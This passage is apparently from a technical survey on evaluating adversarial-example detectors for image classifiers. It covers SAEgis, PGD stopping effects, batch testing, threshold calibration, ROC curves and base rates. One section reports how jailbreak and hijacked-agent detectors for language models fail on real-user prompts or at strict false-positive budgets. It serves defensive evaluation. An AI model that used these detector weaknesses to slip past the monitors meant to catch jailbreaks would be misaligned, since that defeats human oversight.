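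To choose them, it gives each feature $i$ a value on each image. The model divides the image into tokens $t$, and $a_{i,t}$ is the feature's activation on one of them:

$$s_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\bigl(1 + |\{t : a_{i,t}(x) > 0\}|\bigr).$$

A feature that peaks at 2 and is active on 9 tokens gets 4.6. If it is active on 99 tokens, it gets 9.2, so spreading over eleven times as much of the image only doubles the value. SAEgis averages these values over clean and over attacked images, takes the difference and keeps the 256 features with the largest. The detection score is the average number of these features active per token:

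$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\bigl(a_{i,t}(x) > 0\bigr).$$

Training the autoencoder takes most of the resources. It was done once, on 500,000 samples, and the model itself stays unchanged. As few as 10 attacked images and 800 clean ones are enough to select a fairly useful set of features.

SAEgis assumes that features that respond to one attack on one kind of image will also respond to other attacks, and to attacks on other kinds of image. This was often untrue when the detector used a single layer. On one set of natural images, it detected 95% of a recent attack's images when the features came from that attack, but only 35% when they came from an older one. Averaging the scores of three layers raised the 35% to 99%. Changing the subject matter led to false positives. With features and a threshold chosen on everyday pictures for a target FPR of 2%, the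 single-layer detector caught 92 of 100 attacks on medical images, but its reported precision implies that it also rejected about 41 of 100 clean ones. Clean medical images activate more of the chosen features than clean everyday pictures do.

### The traces that PGD leaves

Each of these scores reflects a real property of the images that attacks produce, but that property may come from the way a particular attack works rather than being common to adversarial examples in general.

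PGD with a fixed number of steps doesn't stop when the label changes. The cross-entropy for the true label has no upper limit, so the remaining steps push the image deeper into the wrong class. In a two-class problem, the loss is 0.69 when the classes are tied. At a loss of 10, the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.005%, a more confident prediction than it makes for most photographs. Roth and colleagues found that, for 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the label changed on average 43% of the way along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. The rest of the distance only increased the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

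Feinman and colleagues ran a nearly ideal experiment on this. They used the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random start, in one version that stops as soon as the label changes and another that continues for a fixed number of steps. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| | Stops when the label changes | Runs for a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy under attack | 0.57% | 0.57% |
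| Average L2 size of the perturbation | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| Examples with higher dropout uncertainty than the clean image | 83.4% | 4.0% |
| Examples with lower kernel density than the clean image | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| AUC of the two scores combined | 81.1% | 95.4% |

Both versions fool the classifier equally often, but the longer attack is much easier to detect. It also reverses the direction of the uncertainty score, because an image far inside the wrong class keeps its wrong label even when dropout removes half of the units. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector on dropout uncertainty with FGSM examples and tested it on the longer attack, its AUC was 2.65%, so it ranked nearly every adversarial example as less suspicious than the clean images. When they trained it on the longer attack instead, its AUC was 97.32%. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100% because training a logistic regression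 on a single feature does little more than set whether high or low values count as suspicious.

The result also appears in a detector that doesn't use dropout. Lee and colleagues combined kernel density with the network's highest output probability. The detector's AUC against the Basic Iterative Method was 96.8% when trained on that attack and 3.1% when trained on FGSM.

Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0, instead stop as soon as they cross a decision boundary. The resulting images are unusual because the network assigns nearly equal probabilities to two classes, and a little noise may be enough to restore the true label. Even a check on the highest output probability could catch many of them. Xu and colleagues therefore raised the confidence of their attacks. Their networks had a mean confidence of 92% on clean CIFAR-10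 images, so low-confidence adversarial examples would have been too easy to reject.

Even with that adjustment, Feature Squeezing did best against the attacks with the smallest perturbations. At an FPR of about 5% on CIFAR-10, it detected every example from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, 55% of those from the Basic Iterative Method and 21% of those from FGSM. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the last two, both earlier attacks, were the hardest to detect. They suspect that squeezing removes small perturbations well but not large ones. If so, the detection rate partly measures how small the attacker kept the perturbations.

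By definition, an adversarial example can lie as far from a decision boundary as a typical photograph, and the network can be just as confident about it. Roth and colleagues measured an average L2 distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for their PGD examples and 0.27 for clean images. They conclude that distance to the boundary doesn't explain why their own test works. The figures also count against the common belief that adversarial examples sit unusually close to a boundary, at least for this attack. The detector built by Yu, Hu and colleagues requires a clean image to be both stable under noise and close to a boundary, and relies on the difficulty of making an adversarial example meet both conditions.

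Roth and colleagues' noise test detected PGD about equally well at every length from 10 to 1,000 steps, so its success is not limited to short attacks. But all of these runs used an objective that did not account for noise. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the criticism that the test rests on a common misconception, that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. The experiments with stopping rules support this criticism for uncertainty scores, where a change that did not affect the classifier's accuracy reversed the score. For the other scores, the criticism is a reason to run different attacks before drawing conclusions.

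### Scoring a set of inputs

The detectors described so far score one image at a time, whereas *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch. Its detector keeps a reference set of clean images $X$, collects a batch of incoming images $Y$ and tests whether both come from the same distribution. Earlier tests of this kind mostly compared averages in feature space and needed large batches. In one of the paper's experiments, such a test flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of adversarial batches of 20.

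USAD compares the spread of the features instead. With a similarity function $\ell$ between the features of two images, the spread of the clean distribution $P$ is

$$V_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x), f(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x, x' \sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x), f(x'))\bigr].$$

With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, an image's similarity to itself is 1, and the spread of a group of images is 1 minus the average similarity between them. If random clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and incoming images have an average of 0.3, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The first part of the USAD score measures the gap between these spreads. The second part adds Gaussian noise to the images and compares how their features vary together in response, much like Roth and colleagues' test.

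A permutation test sets the threshold. It repeatedly pools the two sets of images, randomly splits them into new sets of the original sizes and recomputes the score. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that 5% of the reshuffled scores exceed. With windows of 10 images and ε = 4/255, USAD flagged nearly every adversarial window.

The assumption is that attacks change either the spread of features or their response to noise. Zhou and colleagues motivate the assumption about noise by saying that adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries, but Roth and colleagues' measurements don't support this for PGD. The assumption about spread is less open to challenge, because a detector can register a spread that is too narrow as well as one that is too wide.

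A false positive means something different when a detector judges sets of images. A detector that scores single images at an FPR of 5% rejects about 50 of 1,000 clean images. For USAD, a false positive is a wholly clean window that the test flags. If 1,000 clean images arrive in 100 separate windows of ten, a 5% FPR produces about five false positives. An operator who discards flagged windows still loses about 50 images, but one who only sends alerts has about five false alerts and loses no images. A single-image detector with a 5% FPR and independent errors would reject at least one image in about 40% of clean windows of ten, compared with the 5% of windows that USAD flags, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$.

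A correct alarm can also lead a system to reject clean images. Zhou and colleagues test windows in which as few as 20% of the images are adversarial. Flagging a window with two adversarial images and eight clean ones counts as a success, but the test doesn't identify the two that caused the alarm. If the system then rejects the whole window, the eight clean images it rejects aren't counted in any false-positive rate. If the windows overlap, as they do when the system runs a new test each time an image arrives, a clean image passes through up to ten of them, any of which could trigger an alarm.

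The guarantee on false alarms is also limited to clean windows from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes can trigger the test too if they affect the same statistics, as a new camera or a new kind of subject might. The test has then correctly detected a change in distribution, even though every image in the window is untampered. An evaluator has to decide whether such a window counts as a false positive before measuring the rate.

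## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

Evaluators usually decide what share of clean inputs the system can tolerate rejecting, then set the detector's threshold to reject that share. This requires only clean data, so the threshold doesn't depend on which attacks the evaluator has.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

The evaluator chooses an allowed FPR, α, and scores a set $C$ of clean inputs that played no part in training the classifier or the detector. If high scores are suspicious, the threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of those scores. In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, slightly simplified,

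$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\bigr),$$

and the detector rejects $x$ if $s(x) > \tau_\alpha$. With 2,000 calibration images and α = 5%, the evaluator sorts the scores from low to high and puts the threshold at the 1,900th, which leaves 100 images above it. For kernel density and other scores where low values are suspicious, the threshold is the 5% quantile and the detector rejects anything below it.

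The evaluator then freezes the threshold and counts rejections in a second set of clean inputs, because the FPR on the calibration set is 5% by construction. Xu and colleagues randomly split their clean images in half, set Feature Squeezing's threshold on one half for an FPR of at most 5%, and measured the FPR on the other. It was 3.98% on MNIST, 4.93% on CIFAR-10 and 8.33% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet halves came from one random split, so a change in the kind of image can't explain the 8.33% false-positive rate. Each half held only about 450 clean images, so chance could have raised the rate. Selection may also have raised it, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected the most attacks, and a threshold that happens to be too low raises both detection and false positives.

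Some evaluations choose the threshold on the same benign inputs they use to test the detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate this way. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying one would have to choose the threshold in advance.

Another common practice is to choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a mix of clean and adversarial inputs. Xu and colleagues oppose this because real inputs are mostly benign, and a detector with high accuracy on a balanced test may still reject far too many benign inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be useful or useless. On a balanced test set, a detector scores 60% if it catches 20% of attacks with no false positives, but also if it catches every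 attack and rejects 80% of clean images.

### From one threshold to a curve

Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five adversarial ones score 0.35, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of operating points:

| Threshold | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
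| 0.32 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting detection rate against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector rejects nothing, to (1, 1), where it rejects everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is 88% here because the adversarial image has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs of one clean and one adversarial image.

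The position on the curve can decide which of two detectors looks better. Xu and colleagues compared Feature Squeezing with *MagNet* (2017), a defence whose detectors use autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce clean images. MagNet rejects an image if the autoencoder reproduces it badly or if the classifier's output changes too much on the reproduction. For a fair comparison, they moved Feature Squeezing's threshold until its FPR matched MagNet's:

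| Dataset | FPR | Feature Squeezing detects | MagNet detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.2% | not measured |
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.5% | not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

At the same false-positive rate on MNIST, MagNet misses about 4% of the attacks and Feature Squeezing about 21%, even though Feature Squeezing has the higher headline detection rate (98.2% against 95.6%). On CIFAR-10, Feature Squeezing still detects more attacks than MagNet when the false-positive rates are matched, but its detection rate falls by more than 22 points.

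### Two detectors with the same AUC

The AUC sums up the whole curve in one number, and that number may say little about the part of the curve that a system would use. Take two hypothetical detectors. Detector A catches 80% of attacks with no false positives, and its curve then rises in a straight line to (1, 1). Detector B's curve rises in a straight line from zero to 100% detection at an FPR of 20% and stays there. With $f$ as the FPR, their areas are

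$$\text{AUC}_A = \int_0^1 (0.8 + 0.2f)\,df = 0.90, \qquad \text{AUC}_B = \int_0^{0.2} 5f\,df + 0.8 = 0.90.$$

| FPR | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 17%. Below that, A is better, and at 1% it detects sixteen times as many attacks as B. B is the better choice for anyone who can tolerate an FPR of 20%.

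The AUC averages the detection rate equally over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01. A detector that catches no adversarial examples at FPRs up to 1% and all of them at higher FPRs would have an AUC of 0.99.

Real detectors have milder forms of the same problem. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a verifier to check a classifier's predictions. Under a detector-aware PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the verifier has an AUC of 79% but detects 21.5% of attacks at 1% FPR. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, also warns that a detector may keep a respectable AUC while detecting almost nothing at a low FPR.

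AUC is useful for checking whether a score carries any signal, and a badly chosen threshold can't distort it. But it can't replace a detection rate at a stated FPR. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% FPR so that readers can compare papers, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

### When attacks are rare

The fraction of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, even though the detection rate and the FPR do not. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 97.6% at an FPR of 5%. The detector raises about 98 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 500 is real.

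The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks and TPR is the detection rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Raising the detection rate hardly helps in this example, since a perfect one would add only two or three true alarms. Lowering the FPR helps a great deal. The next table holds detection at 97.6% throughout, which is generous, because a stricter threshold would normally lower it:

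| FPR | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even with perfect detection, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. With 70% detection at the same FPR, 58% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that the attack share was an assumption, but any share that small would require a similarly low FPR to keep most alarms real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a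 low false-alarm rate means.

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents (language models that act through tools such as email). Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

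Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. They set the main threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not fix the FPR. One detector had an AUC of 87.9%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

The formula implies that this detector's detection rate is only about four times its FPR. Its precision would be about 80% on a balanced test set, but would fall to 31% if one session in ten were an attack and to 4% if one in a hundred were. A published precision is therefore of little use unless the share of attacks in the test set is also reported.

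The composition of the clean data also matters. The benchmark contains ordinary benign sessions and a separate group labeled "hard negatives". At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the proportion of hard negatives among the clean sessions.

The attack share is harder to estimate for adversarial examples than in most other uses of this formula, because attackers decide how often to attack. A system may receive no attacks for a year and then thousands in an afternoon. An evaluator can therefore report the detection rate and FPR, and calculate precision for several plausible attack shares, as Abbasi and colleagues do for 1% to 10%.

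### What a false alarm costs

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a false alarm. If a photo-sharing site asks the user to upload a picture again, the user loses a few seconds. If the input goes to an analyst, the analyst has to spend time reviewing it. A driver-assistance system that discards one camera frame may be able to use the next, but not if it discards twenty in a row. *ARB* uses 1% FPR as its main operating point because a false alarm in its setting means wrongly accusing someone of having used AI, and it cites evidence of bias against non-native English writers.

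Frequent false alarms also make the true ones less useful. Axelsson thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards have grown used to false alarms.

If someone can put a price on both kinds of error, the ROC curve gives the best operating point. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a missed attack and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as

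$$\frac{\text{gain in detection rate}}{\text{increase in FPR}} > \frac{(1-\pi)\, c_f}{\pi\, c_m}.$$

With 100 attacks per million inputs and a missed attack 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10, so each extra percentage point of FPR must add at least ten points of detection to be worthwhile. Detector B gains only five, so it should be switched off. If a missed attack is 5,000 times as harmful, the right-hand side drops to 2, and B should run at an FPR of 20%. In both cases, Detector A should run at its 80% detection rate with no false positives.

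The people who run a system know, or can at least estimate, how much harm false positives and missed attacks would do, and a detector's designers usually can't. *MagNet* accordingly lets the system's requirements determine the allowed FPR. The operator should choose the FPR, and a paper can help by publishing the whole ROC curve or several points on it. Tehabsim and colleagues report results at 5% for comparison with earlier work and at 1% as the setting closer to deployment. Whoever chooses the FPR should do so before seeing detection rates on the test set, because otherwise it is easy to pick the value that makes one's own detector look best.

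### Rejecting an input if any test fires

Many detectors combine several tests and reject an input if any one of them fires. The false positives then add up. Three independent tests, each with an FPR of 2%, have a combined FPR of

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 = 5.9\%.$$

If a detector rejects an image when any of three independent tests does, each test needs an FPR of about 1.7% to keep the combined rate at 5%. Real tests are seldom independent. If each has an FPR of 2%, the combined FPR can range from 2%, when all three reject the same clean images, to 6%, when no two reject the same image.

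MagNet rejects an input if any of its tests flags it. On MNIST it uses two tests, each with its false-positive rate (FPR) limited to 0.1% on the validation images. On CIFAR-10 it uses three, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 1%. If these limits held exactly on new data, the combined FPR would be at most 0.2% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10. When Xu and colleagues ran MagNet on their own classifiers and images, they measured 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10.

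The CIFAR-10 figure is about half the maximum, which suggests that the tests overlap. Two of the three compare the same pair of outputs at different settings, so they probably reject many of the same images. Overlap can't explain the MNIST figure, which is twice the maximum. But Xu and colleagues measured FPR on only about 500 clean MNIST images, so 0.40% is about two images and the maximum is about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance alone.

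When a detector combines several tests, giving each test the full allowed false-positive rate (FPR) can make comparisons with other detectors unfair. In their review of detectors, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran Feature Squeezing with an FPR of 5%. They ran MagNet with two autoencoders and set a separate threshold for each, at an FPR of 1% on MNIST and 5% on other datasets. If the two autoencoders reject different clean images, MagNet's combined FPR could reach 2% on MNIST and 10% on the other datasets, so the two detectors may not have been held to the same limit.

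The simplest way to avoid this is to calibrate the combined rule as a single detector. Feature Squeezing takes the highest of its squeezers' scores and sets one threshold for that maximum, so the 5% applies to the whole rule. However, a shared threshold can make some squeezers less sensitive. On CIFAR-10, cutting the colour depth to 5 bits needs a threshold of only 0.33 when it is the only squeezer, while the median filter needs 1.13. The joint threshold is 1.14, so the colour-depth squeezer must score more than three times as high to reject an input. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better. An evaluator who uses separate thresholds can raise them together until the combined FPR on the calibration set falls to the target.

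False positives also add up when a test runs many times, as in the earlier comparison with windows of ten images. An agent may read many tool outputs during a task, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* also reports the share of tasks in which the detector flags at least one output.

### How many clean inputs are enough

An FPR measured on a finite sample is only an estimate. If a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 clean images, the measured rate is 5%, and its standard error is

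$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it would narrow to between 4.6% and 5.4%.

Verifying a lower FPR takes more clean inputs. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean inputs with no alarms, because if the true FPR were 0.1%, the probability of no alarms in $n$ inputs would be $0.999^n$, which drops below 5% at about $n = 3{,}000$. If one alarm occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,700 inputs. These figures assume independent inputs, and 3,000 consecutive frames from one video camera contain much less information than 3,000 separate photographs.

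The calibration set adds its own error because the threshold depends on the few highest scores in that set. MagNet's limit of 0.1% on 5,000 validation images allows five false positives for each test, so a handful of unusual digits determines each threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes SAEgis, a detector whose threshold is set for an FPR of 2% on only 100 clean images. The threshold lies close to the third-highest score among those images, so the true FPR could be from about 0.6% to 7%. The test set also has only 100 clean images. Even if exactly two of them caused false alarms, matching the target, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from about 0.2% to 7%. The paper states that its procedure ensures an FPR of at most 2%, but that holds only for the calibration images.

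### Thresholds set on curated data

A quantile of clean scores gives the intended FPR only if later clean inputs resemble the calibration set, however large that set is. The SAEgis experiments include a comparison detector that classifies an image by how closely the model's internal activations resemble the averages for clean and for attacked images. When it was set up on medical images with a target FPR of 2% and tested on everyday images, it had a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50% against one of the attacks. On a balanced test, this means it also rejected every clean image.

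If the new clean images instead score lower than the calibration images, the threshold is too high. False positives are then rarer than planned, but the detector may miss attacks that a properly calibrated threshold would catch.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this problem on four chat models, using five detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors compute a score from the model's internal activations or gradients, much as feature-based image detectors do. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the text is.

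They took 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and set each threshold for an FPR of 5%. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that real users typed into chatbots. They removed duplicates and kept the calibration and test prompts separate. The FPRs on ToxicChat were:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
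|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares activations with benign and malicious examples) | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (looks for signs of refusal in activations) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

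Only one of the 20 combinations kept its FPR within 5%. On WildChat, too, only one did. For MTK, the detector the study examines most closely, the FPR on held-out Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%, so using Dolly for both calibration and testing would not have revealed the problem.

Chance explains little of this excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise a measured FPR to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 figures in the table are higher. They also recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, and the FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little, so the excess was not caused by a few obvious jailbreak attempts among the supposedly benign prompts.

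Dolly prompts receive lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold set at a quantile of their scores is too low for real traffic. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that both detectors were built using other Dolly prompts as benign examples, which could make anything from Dolly look more harmless. That can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity doesn't use those examples and its false-positive rate also exceeded the target on every model.

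Calibrating on about 1,000 real-user prompts brought the FPR close to the target. MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. An operator who can't collect data from the system may therefore do better with another source of real traffic than with a curated set.

After the correction, the linear probe's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The higher rates came from a detector that rejected about one in every five or six benign ToxicChat prompts. A threshold set on unrepresentative clean data can therefore inflate the detection rate, even when the evaluator has handled the attacks correctly.

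At the stricter budget of 1%, the paper reports results only for thresholds set on real-user prompts, so it doesn't show how far the Dolly thresholds would have been from the budget. A sample of 200 prompts would have been too small anyway, because about two of them would have determined the threshold. The thresholds set on real-user prompts gave FPRs between 0.4% and 2.0%, or two to ten false alarms among 500 prompts. These FPRs stayed roughly within the budget, but few attacks scored above the threshold. The best average detection rate for any detector that used the model's internals was 41.6%, although average AUCs reached 96.2%.

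ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of a particular system, and WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some of its false positives may be prompts that were correctly flagged. The sizes of the gaps are also specific to these detectors and chat models, and an image detector could do better or worse. The same mechanism applies to image detectors, however, and an evaluator can check for it by measuring the FPR on clean inputs from a second source.

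Small calibration errors can greatly change the detection rate where the ROC curve is steep. One family of jailbreaks in the study appends a specially constructed string to a request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 94.2% for this family. It detected 11.4% of these jailbreaks at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms among 500 benign prompts. The 95% interval for the lower rate, about 3.7% to 7.7%, includes the higher one.

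## Measuring detection when the attacker ignores the detector

Once the threshold is fixed, the evaluator can turn to the attacks. The simplest test is the gray-box one, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. It has six steps:

1. Take test images that played no part in training or calibration, and keep those that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Run PGD against the classifier alone.
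3. Check that every attacked image is inside the budget.
4. Keep the images that the classifier now mislabels.
5. Score them with the detector at the frozen threshold.
6. Report the share that the detector rejects, along with the attack's success rate and the FPR on separate clean images.

### Which attacks to count

A classifier with 89% accuracy mislabels 11 of every 100 clean images. If these images stay in the test, they count as successful attacks even when the attacker changes nothing. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) remove mislabeled images from both the test images and their detector's reference images.

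The budget check should use the image that a real system would receive. That means rounding each pixel to a whole level from 0 to 255 before measuring the largest change. The check should also run the classifier again on the rounded image, because rounding can undo a weak attack.

The detection rate is the fraction of successful attacks that the detector rejects. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD changes the predicted label of 600 of those, for an attack success rate of 600 / 900 = 67%. The detector also reacts to perturbations that don't change the label, and it rejects 300 of the 600 successful attacks and 240 of the 300 failed ones. Its detection rate is 300 / 600 = 50%, because the failed attacks aren't counted.

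| How the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected successes among all successes | 300 / 600 | 50% |
| Rejected images among all attacked images | (300 + 240) / 900 | 60% |
| The same, with every failed attack counted as detected | (300 + 300) / 900 | 67% |

The detection rate is 50%. Counting failed attacks as detections inflates this rate most when the attack is weak. If PGD had changed the label of only 90 of the 900 images, a detector that never rejected anything would have a detection rate of 810 / 900 = 90%. Leaving failed attacks in the denominator can also lower the rate. If the detector in our example rejected only 30 of the 300 failed attacks, dividing all rejections by all 900 images would give (300 + 30) / 900 = 37%.

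Yu and colleagues have a related problem in a supplementary experiment with the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. This attack starts from a heavily changed image and gradually shrinks the change. They counted any image that was still over the budget as detected. Early in a run, most images would be over the budget, so even a useless detector would start with a high score. (The attack also queried the detector, so this wasn't a gray-box test.)

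A paper should report the attack's success rate with the detection rate so that readers can tell how many images detection was measured on, and which ones. If an attack succeeds on 2% of 1,000 images and the failures are removed, only the 20 images that were easiest to attack remain. Abusnaina and colleagues chose the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded more than 50% of the time, because small perturbations are harder to detect. They don't say whether they kept the failed attacks in the test set. If they did, up to half of the "adversarial" images could be images the classifier still labelled correctly.

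### Choosing the attack's settings

The evaluator should choose the budget ε based on the threat the system faces, before seeing any detection rates. Because ε is an upper limit, the test should include smaller values too.

Abusnaina and colleagues run PGD with a budget of 0.02 and 50 steps of 0.002. The steps total 0.1, which is 2.5 times the width of the allowed interval, so any pixel can cross the whole interval. Extra steps can change the detection rate even after the attack has fooled the classifier, so an evaluator should repeat the attack with different numbers of steps, such as 10, 50 and 200.

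An evaluation should run the attack at least twice, once with cross-entropy loss and once with margin loss, because the detection rate can differ sharply between the two.

Abusnaina et al. and Aldahdooh et al. both run untargeted attacks. The usual reason is that these need smaller perturbations, which makes them harder to detect. That makes sense for attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, but the argument is weaker for PGD, which tends to use most of its perturbation budget with or without a target, so it is worth running both targeted and untargeted attacks.

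A complete result, with enough detail for someone else to rerun the test, might read: "Untargeted L∞ PGD (ε = 8/255, 50 signed steps of 1/255, random start, cross-entropy) changed the label of 99% of 2,000 correctly classified images. The detector rejected 85% of the images whose label changed, at a measured FPR of 5.3%."

### Stable under noise, but close to a boundary

Yu and colleagues' detector shows how much these settings can matter. It relies on two properties of natural images. Random noise usually doesn't change a natural image's label, but an attacker who follows the gradient can change it in a few steps. Both can be true because nearby images with the wrong label fill so little of the surrounding space that random noise seldom produces one.

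The detector checks both properties. Its noise test adds Gaussian noise η to the image and measures how much the output probabilities $h$ change:

$$\Delta = \|h(x) - h(x + \eta)\|_1, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

For ImageNet, σ is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The step test attacks the incoming image with PGD and counts the steps $K$ until the label changes. It does this twice, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class. The detector rejects the image if Δ or either count is above its threshold.

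With hypothetical thresholds of 0.5 for Δ and 20 for $K$, a clean photograph with Δ = 0.2 and $K$ = 5 passes both tests. An adversarial example just across a boundary might have Δ = 1.3 and $K$ = 3 and fail the noise test. One deep inside the wrong class might have Δ = 0.1 and $K$ = 60 and fail the step test.

Against a gray-box attacker, detection can rely mainly on the noise test. When Yu and colleagues ran such an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, Δ stayed far above its level for clean images, while the step counts for a chosen class looked the same for adversarial and clean images. The step test is mainly for attackers who make their images stable under noise. It is also slow. Checking a clean image took about five seconds, mostly because the search for any other class may run for up to 1,000 steps.

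Yu and colleagues designed the detector for detector-aware attackers and added the gray-box test for completeness. They attacked a ResNet-101 classifier on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for their experiments. At an FPR of 5%, the detection rates were:

| Attack | Budget (L∞) | Noise and step tests | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 0.03 | 97.6% | 66.9% |
| Margin loss | 0.03 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
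| PGD with cross-entropy | 0.1 | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| Margin loss | 0.1 | 57.0% | 1.4% |

At a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the new detector's results for the two losses differ by half a percentage point, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. At 0.1, or about 25/255, the detector misses 10% of the cross-entropy attacks and 43% of the margin-loss attacks. Yu and colleagues call 0.1 a very strong setting that often distorts images visibly, so a reader could reasonably care more about the top half of the table, but the result in the last row can't be predicted from the first row alone.

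Doubling the FPR to 10% raises worst-case detection only a little, from 57.0% to 67.8%. For Feature Squeezing, the table gives four detection rates at 10% FPR, from 2.0% to 75.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues report that it detects 73.7% on ImageNet at the same FPR, which matches none of the four. Without the attack's budget and loss, a reader can't tell what that figure measures.

### The missing sign

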